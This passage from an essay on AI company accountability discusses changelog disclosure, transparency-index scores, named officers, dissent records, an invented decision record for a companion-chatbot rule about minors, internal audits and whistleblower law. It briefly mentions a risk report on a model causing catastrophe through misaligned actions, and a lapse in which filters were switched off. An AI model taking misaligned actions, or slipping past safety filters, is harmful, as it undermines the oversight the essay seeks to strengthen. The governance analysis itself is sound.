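
Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy could explain some of this, since the people who write a changelog may know the themes of a revision without knowing every sentence that changed. But Zhu points out that this would hide good and bad changes alike. The difference fits better with organizations advertising what they add and saying less about what they loosen, although Zhu does not claim that anyone meant to hide anything.

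The 30% figure is more reliable than the 64%. Claude models did much of the sorting and rechecking under rules that Zhu wrote, and they disagreed mainly about whether the companies had announced a change fully or only partly. The result also depends on how finely one divides a document. When Zhu counted sections instead of single commitments, the stricter figure fell from 64% to 49%.

Zhu proposes an "enumeration duty", under which a developer would list every material change and its direction so that readers could check the list against the text. Current rules require less. California requires a justification within 30 days of a material change to a framework, and the EU code requires a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. Anthropic voluntarily comes closest to Zhu's standard, having published marked-up copies for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest.

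Behavior specifications would need to include reasons as well as a list of changes. OpenAI's changelog entry about side effects would satisfy a duty to list changes without showing why OpenAI made the change or who wanted it.

### What raters are told

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 points of public disclosure. Two of these points concern the people who write and annotate training data, including raters. A company earns one for publishing the instructions it gives them or their vendor, and the other for disclosing their pay, locations and protections.

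OpenAI and Google earned neither point. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, a scored report from Stanford CRFM, the center that runs the index, has "Not disclosed" under both headings. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, the company cites industry guidelines under which workers should receive "verified instructions", which shows that instructions exist but not what they are. xAI, Mistral and Midjourney scored nothing on any of the 12 questions about acquiring data. Meta disclosed its instructions in an earlier edition but then stopped. IBM earned both points.

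A point can mean very little, though. For example, a company earns the labor practices point by stating that it does not know how its data workers are treated.

Google said in its response to the index that detailed reporting about training data gives attackers a "roadmap" for tampering with it. This is a reasonable argument for keeping data sources secret, since someone could plant false material in them, but a much weaker one for hiding a rule that raters must not skip medical questions. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 questions with the same sentence about protecting its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Rater guidelines may well contain trade secrets, because they record what a company has learned about good answers and a rival could copy them, but an hourly wage and a five-minute time limit are not secrets of that kind.

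A company could publish the pay, the time limits and the rules that settle policy, and show the full guidelines to an auditor who has promised confidentiality. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, likewise suggest reporting safety information to government, other companies and civil society, so a company can disclose information without making all of it public.

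Companies have become less willing to take part in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, and that the average score fell from 58 to 41. The drop in scores probably exaggerates the decline in transparency, because the researchers rewrote most of the questions and made several stricter. But seven of the nine companies they scored in both years did worse in 2025.

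The public has reasons besides pay to care about contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which covered an Anthropic risk report, described a lapse that questions about wages or rater instructions would not have uncovered.

### Who approved it

The index also gives a point for an organization chart of the teams that build and release a model. Only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer earned the point. Such a chart shows who reports to whom, but not who approved a particular rule.

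In 2025 Anthropic proposed legislation that would require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and identify a "primarily responsible corporate officer" for carrying it out. Developers would also have to confirm before each launch that they had implemented the framework, and keep old versions of it for at least five years. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* presents the plan as a practical first step that would preserve "private sector agility". California and New York have since required companies to publish frameworks, but not to name the officer responsible.

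Anthropic has such an officer for its own framework and gave the job to co-founder Jared Kaplan in 2024. The credits of its constitution list no equivalent. A company that can make a named person responsible for preventing an epidemic can presumably do the same for how its chatbot talks to teenagers.

Regulators have already tried naming individual auditors, with mixed results. In the late 2000s, Britain began requiring the partner in charge of a company's audit to personally sign the audit report. Joseph Carcello and Chan Li (2013) found that audit quality then improved and fees rose. In 2017, the United States began requiring firms to disclose the partner's name, and Lauren Cunningham and colleagues (2019) found no clear improvement. This may be because American firms put the name on a separate form, while British partners sign the report itself. If so, an AI executive who signs a rule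 may take more care than one whose name only appears in a directory.

Naming junior employees could expose them to harassment, as it might have at xAI. A company could instead name a few senior executives, who are already public figures, identify everyone else by role, and file their names confidentially with a regulator. Even identifying people only by role would have answered much of what Senator Markey asked Meta about who approves examples.

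### Who objected

Anthropic (2025) published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would cause a catastrophe through misaligned actions. The company asked for reviews from METR, an outside evaluator, and from an internal team that stress-tests arguments about such risks. It published both reviews with the report, with some text redacted, so readers can compare the company's view with its reviewers'. Anthropic called this a pilot of "a potential future accountability process".

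This is a useful precedent, but Anthropic invited these reviewers to comment. A company seems less likely to publish an email in which its head of child safety calls a product indefensible, and none of the proposals so far would require it to.

Disclosure might start with the annual public reports that OpenAI must make on progress toward its mission under the agreements behind its 2025 restructuring. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) noted in September that the first report was due soon. The group fears that OpenAI's nonprofit parent may lack the staff and access to oversee the company. OpenAI could help settle this by reporting how often its Safety Advisory Group advised against a launch and how often its leaders went ahead anyway.

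If companies had to publish every objection, people might object less. In 1993 members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee learned that the staff had kept transcripts of their meetings, and the Fed agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) also found more conformity, but concluded that the change did more good than harm because less experienced members prepared more thoroughly. An AI company's employees are easier to dismiss than members of that committee, so it would be safer to show their objections to an auditor or regulator and publish only the totals.

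In the United States, attorney–client privilege lets a company keep legal advice secret, including its lawyers' objections. A company that shares the advice with a regulator will usually lose the right to withhold it from anyone else. But privilege protects what a lawyer and client told each other, not the underlying facts, so a decision record can show that a company lawyer approved a rule on a certain date, and whether the lawyer had reviewed the examples, without repeating any advice.

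### A decision record for one rule

Suppose a company adopts this rule for its companion chatbots: "Characters may be romantic with adults. If a user says or implies that they are under 18, the character must end the romance." The company, the rule and the entries below are invented.

| Field | Entry | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Policy lead for companions | Who chose the words and can explain them |
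| Approvers | Company lawyer (rule only, not examples); vice president of product (everything) | Who agreed, and to what |
| Dissent | Head of child safety wanted proof of age before any romance; the vice president refused because many adults would leave | Whether anyone foresaw the problem, and who overruled them |
| Evidence | In a trial, the model ended the romance with 99% of users who gave an age under 18; nobody tested hints | What the approvers knew |
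| Rater instruction | "Mark down romance after the user gives an age under 18" (guidelines, version 12) | Whether raters applied the rule that the approvers saw |
| Test | 300 prompts in which the user gives an age; the model must pass 98% | Whether the launch gate could have caught the fault |
| Review date | March 1, by the policy lead | Who should have looked again, and when |

In April a 14-year-old tells an AI character about her eighth-grade science teacher, and the character goes on flirting. From the record of who decided what, an investigator can see within minutes that the rule covered the girl's hint about her age but the rater instruction did not, because whoever wrote the instruction had dropped the words "or implies". Whoever wrote the test had left them out too. Without that record, the company could call this an unforeseeable error.

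The vice president had approved everything and could see from the evidence that nobody had tested hints. The head of child safety had proposed a rule that might have prevented the conversation. The policy lead should have reviewed the rule a month earlier, and the investigator would want to know whether the review took place.

The record would give the investigator a place to start and make it hard to blame a rater who had followed version 12 exactly. It wouldn't prove that the bad instruction caused the flirting, since the training mix or a system prompt could also have caused it.

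The company could publish the rule, the approvers' roles and the review date, and give a regulator their names, the dissent and the evidence. It should probably keep the rater instruction and the test from the public, because they would reveal what the model was likely to miss to an adult posing as a child, or to a child who wanted the romance to continue.

A company would struggle to keep such a record for every example in a 200-page manual. It could start with rules about children, suicide or sex, and with any rule that somebody had objected to.

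Staff may also write records to look good. Wan and colleagues report that IBM, the highest scorer in the transparency index, copied the format of the researchers' sample answers in almost every reply. Following a template is fine, but a company could also fill in the dissent field with a trivial objection that it was happy to share. An auditor could pick a few records at random and ask the people listed in them whether they remember the decision that way.

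It also helps to write the record before anyone knows the result. Since 2000, researchers running large clinical trials in the United States have had to register them and state in advance what they will measure. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large government-funded trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Medical research changed in other ways too, but researchers had probably been choosing whichever outcome looked best. If a team writes down a target of "98% of 300 prompts" before testing its chatbot, it can't later accept 90% without changing the record.

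### Audits inside the company

Someone has to check that the records exist and make sense. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that companies audit their own AI systems before launch. The auditors would work for the company but not for the team that built the system. They would go through five stages:

1. **Scoping.** They compare the product's purpose with the company's stated principles and consider whom it might harm.
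2. **Mapping.** They interview staff and work out who is involved in building the system.
3. **Collecting documents.** They gather the descriptions of the data and the model, and note what is missing.
4. **Testing.** They try to make the system fail, and rank the risks by likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with what the company expected, write a plan to fix the problems and assemble a file on how the system came to be designed as it was.

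The last idea comes from medical device makers, who must keep such a file. At the third stage, auditors would compare the companion chatbot's rule with the rater instruction and probably notice the missing words.

Companies have adopted parts of these proposals. Many publish descriptions of their models before or at launch, and Anthropic has a stress-testing team. The EU code also suggests an internal check on how a company manages the most serious risks. No company discussed here is known to have published an audit that follows a behavior rule from its author to its raters.

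Internal auditors also depend on the company they audit, as NASA's safety staff did. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, led Google's team on the ethics of AI. Both had left within about a year of its publication, after a dispute that began over a different paper, on the risks of language models. Google dismissed Mitchell and said Gebru had resigned, but Gebru said she had been fired. Raji and others have argued, as Zhu notes, that internal audits cannot replace outside oversight.

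### When the record is missing or false

If the vice president deletes the objection from the record of the companion rule, an auditor who reads the file will find nothing wrong. Apart from the vice president, only the head of child safety and perhaps a few colleagues will know the objection existed, and they may lose their jobs if they say so. Kokotajlo and Ball therefore included whistleblower protection among their four proposals and suggested starting from the version in SB 1047.

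California enacted a narrower version in SB 53. It protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. A chatbot flirting with a 14-year-old would not count as a catastrophic danger. An older California law protects employees who report a suspected violation of any law, but to be protected under it, the head of child safety would need good reason to think that the flirting, or what the company had told the public about it, was illegal.

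Raters have less protection because many are independent contractors. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect contractors as well as employees who report violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond to a substantial danger to public safety or health, and they could not sign these rights away. The confidentiality agreements that kept Project Lily's raters anonymous would then be less of an obstacle to telling the government about a danger. A complaint that guidelines reward flattery would probably not qualify.

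The European Union's whistleblower rules cover people who work for contractors and subcontractors, and the AI Act applies those rules to reports of violations of the Act. A rater in Poland who learned that a chatbot manipulated children in a way the Act bans could therefore report it with some protection, but a rater in Kenya who worked on the same chatbot might have none.

Legal protection is of limited use if employees don't trust the people who receive their reports. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, wants companies to publish their whistleblowing policies and then track how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous, how often retaliation occurs and whether those who reported were satisfied. It was preparing evaluations of Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies. A company that receives few or no reports may have few problems, or its employees may be afraid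 to report them. Fear is the more likely explanation if nearly all the reports it does receive are anonymous.
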